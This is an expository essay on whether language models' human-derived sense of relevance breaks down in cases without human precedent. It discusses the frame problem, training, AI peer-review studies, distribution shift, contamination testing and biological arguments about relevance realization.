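# Whether borrowed relevance fails where human precedent runs out

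## What it means to borrow a sense of relevance

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. People now use them to review research, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This work depends on relevance, the bearing that a fact, an option or a question has on what someone is trying to do or cares about. A language model borrows its sense of relevance from people, through the texts they wrote, the ratings they gave and the instructions they type. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about the limits of this borrowed relevance. Some expect it to fail where there is no human precedent, meaning no earlier human experience that shows what mattered in a similar case. This may be true of frontier science, games played above human level, and tasks that run for days without anyone checking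 on them. Others see no such limit, or place it elsewhere.

A case from cryptography shows this ability. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a preprint that claimed a long-sought result about SNARGs, very short proofs that let one computer convince another that a statement is true. Researchers ran the preprint through an internal Google language model, which flagged a mismatch between the paper's definition and its construction. The definition required certain short digests of a proof to agree for every possible choice of random numbers, but the construction made them agree only with high probability. The security argument depended on the stronger version, though a reader could easily take the difference for a technicality. An attacker who found one of the bad random values could forge a proof of a false statement, so the main theorem did not follow. Two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain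 and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed the flaw, and Guan and Yogev added a note in red to their paper. Guan and Yogev describe the case with David Woodruff in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), and mention that the model also flagged other, less relevant issues.

Spotting an oddity is easier than this. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) describes changing one line of *The Great Gatsby* to make Mr. Carraway a software engineer. The company's model found the line in 22 seconds, but that line clashed with everything around it. In the preprint, both passages read well, and the difference between them mattered only because of their bearing on the security argument. Nobody had told the model which line to distrust, so where did the ability come from?

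### The frame problem

The puzzle is older than language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked on AI systems that reason by formal logic, asked how to write down what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. Painting a box does not move it, for example, but a strictly logical program needs a separate statement to that effect. With M actions and N properties, it needs almost M × N such statements. Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts. Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for a broader one. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system with no magic in it can think and act in ways that are sensitive to "context-dependent relevance".

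Suppose a robot lifts a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The cup and the spoon lying in it have moved, but the tea-pot and the room temperature are unchanged. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is ready to fill, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that a patch of shelf is bare. A designer could try to write rules for which facts matter in which context. The robot would then have to recognise the context, which it can do only by its relevant features, and picking those out requires a wider context. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, called this "a regress of contexts". The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that nobody can rule out any fact in advance, since any fact could turn out to be relevant.

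Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the difficulty of judging relevance with a story about three robots. The first, R1, must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of each action before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on the revolutions of the wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot labels every consequence relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. The third robot fails because dismissing each fact takes work, and a system that does this one fact at a time will never finish.

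Dennett gave R1 a single task, "to fend for itself", and R1 needed the battery for energy. That need determined what R1 should save, but not which consequences of pulling the wagon it should consider. An imaginary robot proves nothing about real ones, but the story illustrates that needing something is different from knowing what is relevant to it.

### Where a language model gets its sense of relevance

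*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a change from an older approach, which explored every logically possible course of events and scored each one, to language models, which predict what text would plausibly follow the text they are given. A language model need not examine the immense number of continuations that are merely possible. The result therefore depends on what the model treats as plausible.

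A language model first learns its sense of relevance from human writing. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token the human author wrote becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where xₜ is the token at position t.

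Relevance comes in as a by-product. Imagine a line from a medical record: the patient came by bus, wore a blue coat and had an allergy to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed… The bus and the coat do nothing to narrow down the next word, and the allergy does. A model in which allergies have more influence on the names of drugs will predict better, and over many such lines training strengthens that influence. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives an account of the same process in terms of weights. They start out small and similar, as if every earlier word mattered about equally to the next, and irrelevance comes to show as a weight at or near zero. (Real models combine many circumstances across many layers, so no single weight means "coats do not matter".)

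The model also uses its weights to select what is relevant in each new text, through a mechanism called self-attention. At each position it computes a score for every earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and draws on the tokens in proportion to their shares. The penicillin allergy gets a large share when a drug name is due and perhaps almost none when the next word is the name of the ward. Scoring every earlier token takes only one pass of arithmetic over a finite text, which is much less computation than proving theorems about irrelevant details such as the walls.

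The word "borrowed" fits because the pattern in the records has a cause outside them. Doctors write down allergies because allergic reactions can kill patients. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue more generally in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that human language is tied to experience and to people's dealings with one another, and that models pick up the statistical patterns of all this, including clichés and biases. People write down only part of that experience and interaction. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes whatever connection a model's words have to the world as "human-delivered", a term that could also describe relevance. If nobody wrote something down, because it was too obvious or because nobody had met the case, a model cannot simply copy it from the text.

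Developers next train the model on judgments of its own answers. In one method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If a rater prefers a summary that starts with a drug's side effects to one that mentions them near the end, the rater passes on a view about what matters, and the model may apply that view to summaries no rater has seen.

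Another method replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. The model borrows less this way. It still has a supplied goal, meaning an aim or score that a designer or user sets, but the important intermediate steps are found by trial and error instead of being marked by a person. How far such feedback can replace human examples is one of the main points in dispute.

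A model can also borrow a sense of relevance from its prompt. In the cryptography case, the researchers wrote a prompt with several stages. They instructed the model to look for errors and possible improvements, then to criticise its own findings, check every derivation and make sure that any alleged error was substantive, and then to repeat the process. They did this because simply asking a model to check a proof often produces a superficial review, so some of the judgment the model showed came from them.

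*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) describes a small test in which one new instruction changes which facts are relevant. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including mimosas in bloom, free ice cream at a mall, an apartment building close to collapse and delayed trains. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must decide which facts affect the route. The visitor then asks to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the delays relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently high over five trials, while the small open models' scores varied. The test is the work of one independent researcher who devised her own scoring scheme, and its facts come from ordinary city life.

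Training text, ratings and checkable rewards shape the model before anyone uses it. After release, its weights normally stay the same until the developer trains it again, but the text it receives keeps changing, including requests, documents, corrections, results from other programs and notes the system has written for itself. A user who types "no, the other problem" is supplying relevance just as the medical records did. In most of the successes described in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, human experts filtered the output and narrowed the focus as they went.

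The researchers did not always choose the problem. In one case they gave the model a paper on online algorithms and asked only that it find an open question there and solve it. The model picked a conjecture and refuted it with a counterexample of three items and two agents. Even then, the paper had already singled out the conjecture and stated what would follow from it. A system that works alone for days has less of this help. After the opening instruction, it gets mostly its own output and whatever its tools return.

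### How well the borrowing works in familiar cases

Peer review is a reasonable place to look for borrowed relevance, because models can draw on a great deal of human writing about what is wrong with scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI systems. Between 82 and 86 percent of the AI systems' criticisms were correct, compared with 92 percent for the journal reviewer whom the scientists judged best on each paper. But the AI systems' correct criticisms scored higher on significance, at 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for that reviewer's.

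Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The prompt listed the journal's criteria and limited each AI reviewer to five points, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine, and a reviewer limited to five points will tend to leave out typos. Two scientists rating the same criticism also agreed on its significance only 60 percent of the time. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that the models cannot tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised were correct about as often as the others, but the scientists rated fewer of them highly significant (58 percent, compared with 64 percent). Perhaps the models judge importance more reliably where they have human precedent to draw on. But the difference is small, and a criticism does not lack precedent just because a few reviewers missed it.

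The evidence from summaries is less favourable. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 13 models, none later than 2024, which summarised documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. Whatever remains in the shortest summary counts as what the model treats as most important. The models' choices were very consistent but matched the ratings of human experts only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.35 for the best model. Physicians rated the statistical results of clinical trials five out of five for importance, while the models' summaries implied a rating of about half that. The experts also disagreed with each other, and their ratings of what matters in the discussion section of an astrophysics paper correlated at just 0.16. But the models matched people poorly even on meeting transcripts, where the experts agreed fairly well, so disagreement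 among experts cannot fully explain the weak match.

### Stakes, and two claims that come apart

Stakes are ways in which events can go well or badly for the system itself. A patient has a stake in a diagnosis, but the thermometer used to make it does not. Precariousness is a stricter condition, in which a being must keep acting to maintain itself or it will cease to exist. A bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing its membrane, whereas a stone persists without doing anything. Someone who has bet on a horse has a stake in the race even though their survival doesn't depend on it.

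A language model's files stay on the disk whether it answers well or badly, and somebody else pays for the electricity. In training, engineers adjust the model's weights using a number they call "reward", but it would take a further argument to show that a low number is bad for the model. So we will assume that today's models have nothing at stake, and that borrowed relevance works tolerably well in familiar cases. We still need to ask whether it fails in unfamiliar ones and, if it does, whether the lack of stakes is the reason.

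A system may judge well what matters to us even if nothing matters to it. Durt and colleagues treat these as separate issues. They deny that the success of language models is any sign of sentience, but they grant that, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", models seem to know which facts are relevant in many situations. The AI reviewers presumably had no stake in the fate of the papers, yet they found significant flaws. A dog has a great deal at stake in its own life but can't tell which clause of a lease should worry its owner, so having stakes doesn't guarantee good judgment on someone else's behalf.

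The first claim implies the second only with the extra premise that, where human precedent runs out, only a being for which things can go well or badly can tell what is relevant. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues defend a premise of this kind and tie it to the precariousness of living things.

Evidence for or against the premise is hard to find. A system that fails in an unfamiliar case may lack stakes, but it may also lack knowledge, lose track of a long document, or never have received the right instructions. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to a weak grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of content across long papers and their supplements, and a habit of overstating minor issues. That habit is a failure of relevance, and it occurred in familiar territory. Similarly, a success counts against the premise only if the case lacked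 precedent. Guan and Yogev had missed the flaw in their new preprint, but a construction that doesn't meet its own definition is a very old kind of mistake.

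## Three ways a situation can lack human precedent

Many cases, like the flaw in Guan and Yogev's preprint, are only partly new, so it helps to ask what exactly is new about them.

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a robotic laboratory for a month and tells it to find a better battery electrolyte, the substance that carries charged atoms between a battery's two electrodes. In the first week, the agent finds a compound that nobody has tested. Chemists have tested thousands of related compounds, though, and they know what to measure, such as how well it conducts and whether it catches fire. The compound is a novel instance, meaning a new case of a familiar kind, and the agent can judge it by familiar standards.

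In the second week the agent tries very high pressures, at which the usual links between a molecule's structure and its behaviour stop holding. A good electrolyte is still one that makes a good battery, but no chemist has described this regime, and nobody knows which features of a molecule make it good there. This is a novel domain, a field where the standard of success is known but no human has learned the regularities.

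In the fourth week, a side reaction ruins a cell. It leaves a film on one electrode that grows and breaks apart, and each piece carries the same pattern of defects as the original. Under the agent's instructions, this counts as contamination. If the film were a cheap fertiliser, the agent could judge its value by existing human standards. But a chemist might consider this film a nuisance while a biologist might see a primitive form of heredity, and they might not agree on what it would have to do to count as a success or as important. The case therefore calls for a novel standard of importance.

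### What distribution shift covers

Machine learning researchers have standard terms for some of this. A predictor learns to predict a label y, such as whether a compound survives charging, from an input x, such as the compound's structure. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given input. If either changes between training and use, researchers call this distribution shift. They call data out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from the training data.

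Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. For a small example with numbers, suppose the agent's predictor is wrong about 5 percent of carbonates and 30 percent of sulfones, two families of solvent. If 90 percent of the training compounds were carbonates, its overall error rate there was 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent. If 80 percent of the compounds it meets during the month are sulfones, the error rate rises to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 percent, though the chemistry hasn't changed at all. (A single untested compound need not involve any shift, since almost every input is new in some detail.)

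Under concept shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) produced a pure case in *Need is All You Need* by swapping the labels "zero" and "nine" in a collection of handwritten digits. They were testing whether a network adapts better when its own functioning depends on its answers. In the laboratory, suppose 80 of every 100 sulfones survive charging at normal pressure and the predictor can't distinguish them. Its best policy is to answer "survives" every time, which is right 80 times in 100. If only 30 of the same 100 survive at high pressure, the same policy is right 30 times.

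Novel instances can be matched with covariate shift, but novel domains match concept shift only loosely. If the designers had included pressure in x, P(y|x) would never have changed, and the agent would have moved to inputs that the training data left out. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the problem goes beyond terminology. The usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old rule and the new one over a set of inputs. Where there are no training data, the old rule could take any value, so the measure could too. Their replacement pairs new inputs with old ones, mostly nearby, and compares the labels within each pair. In effect, it measures how far a new case departs from its nearest precedents. But someone has to define "near" and obtain labels in the new domain.

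The film on the electrode fits neither definition, because both assume that each input x has a correct label y, or at least a definite probability of each label, P(y|x), even if the system doesn't know it. For the film, y would be "important" or "unimportant", and people dispute which is correct.

Concept shift does not cover this case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes concept shift as arising when new knowledge changes the definition of a label, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term for the appearance of new classes. If scientists eventually agree that the film matters, a historian could describe the change in either way, but the agent has to decide in the fourth week whether to keep the cell or throw it away, when there is no new definition to learn. Letting y stand for people's opinions doesn't help either,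 because a finding that half of all chemists would call the film important describes the disagreement without settling who is right.

### Why "unprecedented" is hard to establish

To show that a case lacks precedent, a researcher has to show that no precedent appears in a model's training data, which is enormous and which most developers don't publish. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could search the training data of Olmo 3 because its developers had released it. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, one test question is to write a program that flattens a list of lists, and the training data contained a program that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

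They found at least one such duplicate for 76 percent of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1 percent of the much larger collection from the first stage, so the true figures may be higher. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. A test question can therefore repeat a problem from the training data even if its exact text never appeared there.

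The same difficulty affects research mathematics. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind system attempted 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. Experts found that 13 of its answers were correct and addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask, but the literature already contained solutions to eight of those problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that finding these earlier solutions was harder than checking the proofs. As they searched, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five, and they call five an upper bound. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. Another problem closely resembled a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

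*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that an AI system solved without human help. A volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none, though according to the write-up, nobody can prove that none exists. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human arguments. So even if there was no earlier solution to copy, the system may have had plenty of precedent for which steps were worth trying.

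Precedent comes in degrees. The closest is the same case in the same words, followed by the same problem in other words, and then a different problem that can be solved with a similar idea. If any analogy counts as precedent, nothing is unprecedented, and the claim that borrowed relevance fails without precedent can never be tested. Language models routinely deal with unprecedented cases if only an exact copy counts. To test the claim usefully, we have to state how distant the nearest precedent is and in which respect.

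### How researchers test for it

In one common design, developers train a model on text from before a cutoff date and ask it for something people discovered later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. Facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model because the filter missed some later text. Misdated documents and later introductions to old books are typical sources of such leaks. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is not a substitute, because this does not reliably remove the later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

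Leaks are also hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't prove there was none, because models also forget things they were trained on. Even a perfect cutoff excludes only copies of a later idea, not the earlier work behind it. By 1904, Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that Einstein would later reinterpret, so a model with a cutoff at the end of that year could still have been trained on them.

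Other researchers keep the modern model and disguise the case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to say which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation. It was right 87 percent of the time with the original names and 48 percent with every name replaced, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy on the relativity episode stayed at 100 percent because the formula is recognizable whatever its symbols are called. Accuracy on two made-up episodes also fell, from 83 to 25 percent. The model could not have remembered those from history books, so the names must have supplied hints as well as memories. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, but it shows how easily a model's recognition of a case can be mistaken for judgment.

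A second design holds out a whole field, and the best example is close to the electrolyte case. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 700 tasks, each of which removes a group of materials from the training data and tests models on that group. In some tasks, the group was every compound containing a particular element. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The strongest model scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the missing elements, although its training data had no examples of how the missing element bonds with others.

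Li and colleagues think most of this success was not in a novel domain. The models represented an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element often fell between similar elements in the training data. When magnesium was the missing element, 76 percent of the test compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. For oxygen, 87 percent lay outside such regions, and R² for those compounds was close to zero. More data did not help with the hard cases. When the training set for the hydrogen task grew from ten thousand to a million compounds, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold.

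Even then, the models could still rank hydrogen and oxygen compounds to some extent (the correlations were 0.7 and 0.9), because they overestimated the energies fairly consistently. These are specialist predictors that were given the quantity to predict, so the results don't directly show how a language model would judge what matters. They do show that a person's sense of what is new can be a poor guide to what is new for a machine. How new a case is depends partly on how the system represents it. A language-based model that treated each element as a separate word did worst on most of the missing elements.

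Third, a situation can lack human precedent because the task is newly invented. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on pre-1931 text in Python, a programming language created decades later. The models got a few example programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Python was new to the model, but shifting letters to hide a message is an ancient technique described in books from before 1931. A model can't have memorised the answers to a new task, but it can still use old ideas to solve it.

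The strictest design uses unsolved problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks it above both rediscovery and time cutoffs, provided that researchers record the question, the system and the human contributions before the result is known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) came close by choosing 68 open problems in advance, allowing $300 for each and requiring computer-checked proofs. Only the newest model tested solved any, and 63 were still open when the results appeared. Such a solution cannot come from a published answer unless the search for one missed something. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a similar collection, had to drop a problem after its answer was found in the literature. But people chose these problems for their interest, so the design measures skill at solving problems, not at finding them.

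All of these designs need an answer key, such as a measured energy, a working program or a valid proof. They can test judgment in novel instances and domains, but not directly under a novel standard of importance. Time cutoffs come closest, because a researcher can check whether a model picks out the work that later generations valued. But that check uses the standard that eventually won as its answer key, so it doesn't directly test judgment while the standard is still in dispute.

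### Where each kind of novelty turns up

Superhuman play in Go and chess is the clearest example of a novel domain. A program may reach positions that no human knows how to assess, but the rules determine who has won.

Frontier science contains all three kinds of novelty. Much of it consists of novel instances, such as the next compound or an open conjecture that a known method may settle. Sometimes the regularities are unknown too. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that when Einstein worked out general relativity, there were too few observations to infer the theory from them. Standards can also be in dispute. Lorentz's theory and special relativity gave the same equations, so experiments could not decide between them, and physicists had to judge whether eliminating the ether, the supposed medium for light, counted as progress. This standard wasn't wholly new, since scientists had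 long valued simplicity, but they had no agreed way to weigh it.

Long unsupervised tasks mostly produce novel instances, and produce many of them. Each step may be ordinary, but the agent can cause a covariate shift as its input gradually fills with its own notes and results, which can differ from anything in its training text. A long task can also reach a choice that the instructions don't cover, as in the fourth week at the laboratory.

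The film combines all three. It formed from an untested compound, at pressures nobody understands, and nobody has agreed on what would make it important. Even so, the agent has some precedent. It has surely read about Alexander Fleming, who noticed in 1928 that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and killed the bacteria around it, which led to penicillin. But people rarely write about the contaminated dishes they were right to throw away. The agent's reading would encourage it to look at the film again, but would give it much less guidance on when to stop.

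## The view that only a being with something at stake can tell what matters

Some biologists and philosophers hold that only a being with something at stake can tell what matters. A chemist who opened the ruined cell and saw the film might throw away the most important discovery of her career, or waste a year studying dirt. The agent in charge of the laboratory has nothing to lose either way, so on this view only the chemist can tell whether the film matters.

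Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues give the fullest version of the view in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They use "relevance realization" to mean the process by which a living thing picks out what matters in its situation, and so turns a vague predicament into a definite problem. They argue that every organism does this, even bacteria, and that no computer does.

### Small worlds and large worlds

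Their case starts with the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, someone has settled in advance what can happen and what counts as a solution, so every problem is well defined. Chess is a small world because its rules list the pieces, the moves and the ways to win. A player never has to wonder whether anything else, such as the smell of the board, matters. In a large world, most problems are ill defined, and information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. No one has listed, and perhaps no one could list, everything that might matter there.

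Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that an object has an indefinite number of uses, and that knowing one use doesn't let anyone deduce the next. In one of their examples, someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and holds it in place with duct tape, although no manual describes a cork as roofing material. In another, an engine block drives a car but can also serve as a paperweight, a wine rack (the bottles go in the cylinders) or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who knows only that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't deduce that its corners will crack a coconut.

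These authors hold that programs operate only in small worlds. A program's code, data and hardware fix everything it can represent, and a person outside it sets its target. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this to language models too. Their task of completing phrases from correlations in a huge body of text is very broad, but they did not choose it, and in his view the correlations were already in the text. In such a world, Jaeger and colleagues write, "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time", because somebody else has already done the selecting. On this account, programs have not solved the frame problem, because it does not arise in small worlds.

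### Where an organism gets its goals

An organism needs goals of its own because nobody else sets them. Jaeger and colleagues trace these goals to self-manufacture. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell keeps that composition within limits by controlling what crosses its membrane, which is made of the fats and proteins it has produced. Each process keeps the others going, and if they stop, the cell dies. The cell differs in this way from a candle flame, which sustains itself for a while but doesn't make its wick.

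This circular arrangement gives the cell a first goal, to go on existing, and with it a first standard of good and bad. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. It does this without thinking, through a response shaped by evolution, but sugar is still good for the bacterium in a way that a high score is not good for a chess program. Anyone can save the program, delete it and reload it years later, and it will play just as well.

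Philosophers of the enactive school, who treat cognition as something living bodies do as they interact with the world, call this sense-making. For Evan Thompson, sugar is food only in relation to something that can live on it. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that bare survival is all or nothing, and so cannot make one option slightly better than another. So an organism must also register that it is drifting towards trouble and adjust in time. What counts as trouble depends on the creature. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill through water as if it were syrup, with a porpoise, which is hardly affected by water's viscosity but needs a streamlined body to deal with its flow. John Haugeland, another philosopher, had complained decades earlier that computers "don't give a damn".

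### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the whole argument out as a list, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A feature of a situation is relevant only in relation to a goal, which it helps or hinders.
2. So a being can tell what is relevant to it only if it has goals of its own.
3. Only beings that must keep producing themselves in order to exist have goals of their own.
4. AI systems do not produce themselves. People build them, power them and set their targets.
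5. So nothing is relevant to an AI system, and it cannot realize relevance.
6. Where people have already framed a problem, a system can rely on their framing. Where nobody has, only relevance realization can supply one.
7. So AI systems will fail in cases without human precedent.

Jaeger and colleagues argue for each step up to the claim that nothing is relevant to an AI system. The step about framing links that claim to performance, and Roli and colleagues come closest to stating it. They write that an algorithm cannot want anything, and that without goals it cannot find new uses for things unless someone has defined those uses in advance or they follow logically from what someone has defined.

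### Whether a program can judge relevance at all

Jaeger and colleagues also argue more directly that no algorithm can judge relevance, which would mean that giving a program something to lose would not help. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the features of the world that might matter. Nor can anyone define relevance in general, because the features that matter in different situations have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an organism fit in every environment. A program that searches for the relevant features first needs to know where to search, which leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described. They conclude that no limited being can write a complete formal theory of relevance, and that organisms, which judge relevance all the time, must do it by some means other than computation.

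The conclusion about a complete theory is plausible, but the conclusion about computation does not follow from it, because organisms have no complete theory of relevance either. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, although the authors point out that there sometimes isn't much food at the top. It gets by with a mechanism that worked well enough for its ancestors, and perhaps a program could get by in the same way.

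The regress argument has a similar weakness. It applies to a system that has to work out where to look before it looks. Neither the bacterium nor a language model has to do this. Evolution has equipped the bacterium to detect some chemicals and not others, and training has fixed the weights with which the model scores every earlier word. Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb can't stop the regress, because an agent must first recognise that a rule fits its situation. The need for recognition is real, but recognition has to start somewhere in a bacterium too. If an evolved receptor is a good enough starting point, they need to explain why trained weights are not. They could say that training has a target and evolution has none, but that difference concerns where goals come from and has no bearing on the limits of computation.

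They also cite Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If mathematics cannot be completely formalized, they argue, it is not surprising that the world cannot be either. The analogy is fair, but a limit on each formal system does not show that people, let alone bacteria, can do what such systems cannot.

Their remaining support comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computation can completely capture a system whose working parts all produce one another, as those of a cell do. Jaeger grants that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production, and that researchers have long known how to do this. He denies only that such a program would capture everything about a living thing. He and his colleagues then set computability aside because, they say, it makes no sense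 to ask whether organisms are computable if nobody can fully formalize them. Their case therefore depends entirely on the argument about formalization.

Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, though never in its entirety. A weather model leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere and still helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. What an imitation of relevance realization leaves out might be what a chemist needs when she looks at a strange film, or it might make no difference to her, and their argument doesn't establish which. So even if relevance realization can't be fully computed, that isn't a reason to expect poor judgment from an algorithm.

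The claim that a small world is "predefined" is also unclear. *Emergence of Organisms* (Roli and Kauffman, 2020) discusses robots that researchers evolve inside a simulator. Such robots can exploit a mistake in the code, such as an error in the energy rule that lets a robot gain energy by moving backwards. Roli and Kauffman exclude these cases on the grounds that they show only that the designer did not know the simulator well enough. But for the designer, such a case is unprecedented. Nobody had listed moving backwards as relevant to energy, yet the evolving robots could still discover it. Roli and Kauffman can fairly answer that the code already implied it. But then "small" means only that rules fix what will happen, and a world of that kind can still contain a great deal that no human has thought of.

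### Goals of one's own

The longer argument does not depend on any of this, but it does assume that only self-maintaining beings have goals of their own, and not everyone who works on agency accepts that. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) instead defines an agent as a system whose goals and actions always depend on the history it can access, its changing repertoire and its environment, and affect these in turn. Jaeger similarly describes an organism's goals, actions and opportunities as continually reshaping one another, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition does not require a metabolism. They think engineers might build such an agent by combining an existing architecture for language-model agents with a module like Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

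According to *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), people who see thinking as computation over representations can comfortably call a language model an agent, but embodied and enactive theories have requirements that make the label very doubtful.

The boundary between organisms and machines is not quite firm even among the view's defenders. Roli and Kauffman borrow from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the idea that an organism survives as long as it keeps certain essential variables, such as its energy supply, within limits. They add that this notion of survival easily extends to achieving goals. An engineer could then make the quality of an electrolyte one of a machine's essential variables. The defenders would object that the engineer has decided what is good for the machine. Evolution likewise determined what is good for a bacterium, but it had no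 purpose to impose. A bacterium that stopped pursuing its goal would also soon cease to be a bacterium, whereas the machine would still exist if someone deleted the electrolyte from its list. The bacterium's goal is its own in that clear sense, so we can grant the premise.

### From having no stakes to judging badly

Jaeger and colleagues are careful to claim only that a being for which nothing can be good or bad has no way to realize what is relevant to itself. If this describes machines, then nothing is relevant to them, but a machine may still tell what is relevant for somebody else, as the AI reviewers did. A defender may answer that people do this by drawing on their own experience of loss. But the AI reviewers did it without such experience, so the answer can hold at most for cases where other people's experience gives no guidance. That narrower claim is the earlier step about framing,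 which needs its own argument.

One difficulty with this view is that the need to stay alive offers little guidance about what matters in number theory. Two mathematicians can share that need equally and still disagree about whether a conjecture deserves ten years of work. It isn't obvious how having a body to maintain would help either of them see which theorem is important.

The best answer draws on *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024), which follows Thompson and Francisco Varela in finding precariousness beyond the biological level. Skilled activity has its own tensions, and so do dealings between people, since a conversation or a joint project can always break down. The levels affect one another: societies arrange meal times around hunger, and the food they make available affects people's bodies. A defender can extend this to mathematics. A mathematician belongs to a community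 whose projects may stall, and she may have staked her reputation on one of them. The theorem then matters to her through a long chain of things that can go wrong, with her metabolism far back in it. Jaeger and colleagues add the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's point that every way of describing the world is partial, and that someone who really cares takes responsibility for her own description and stands up for it, sometimes at great personal sacrifice.

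All this explains rather well why anyone cares about theorems, but less well who can recognise the important ones. Birhane and McGann's own example of "algospeak" shows the difference. Algospeak is the coded vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People coin these words because they have something to lose, perhaps an account or an audience. A model trained on older text would miss the meaning, but so would a person who had been offline for a few years, and either might learn it from a handful of posts without having an account to lose.

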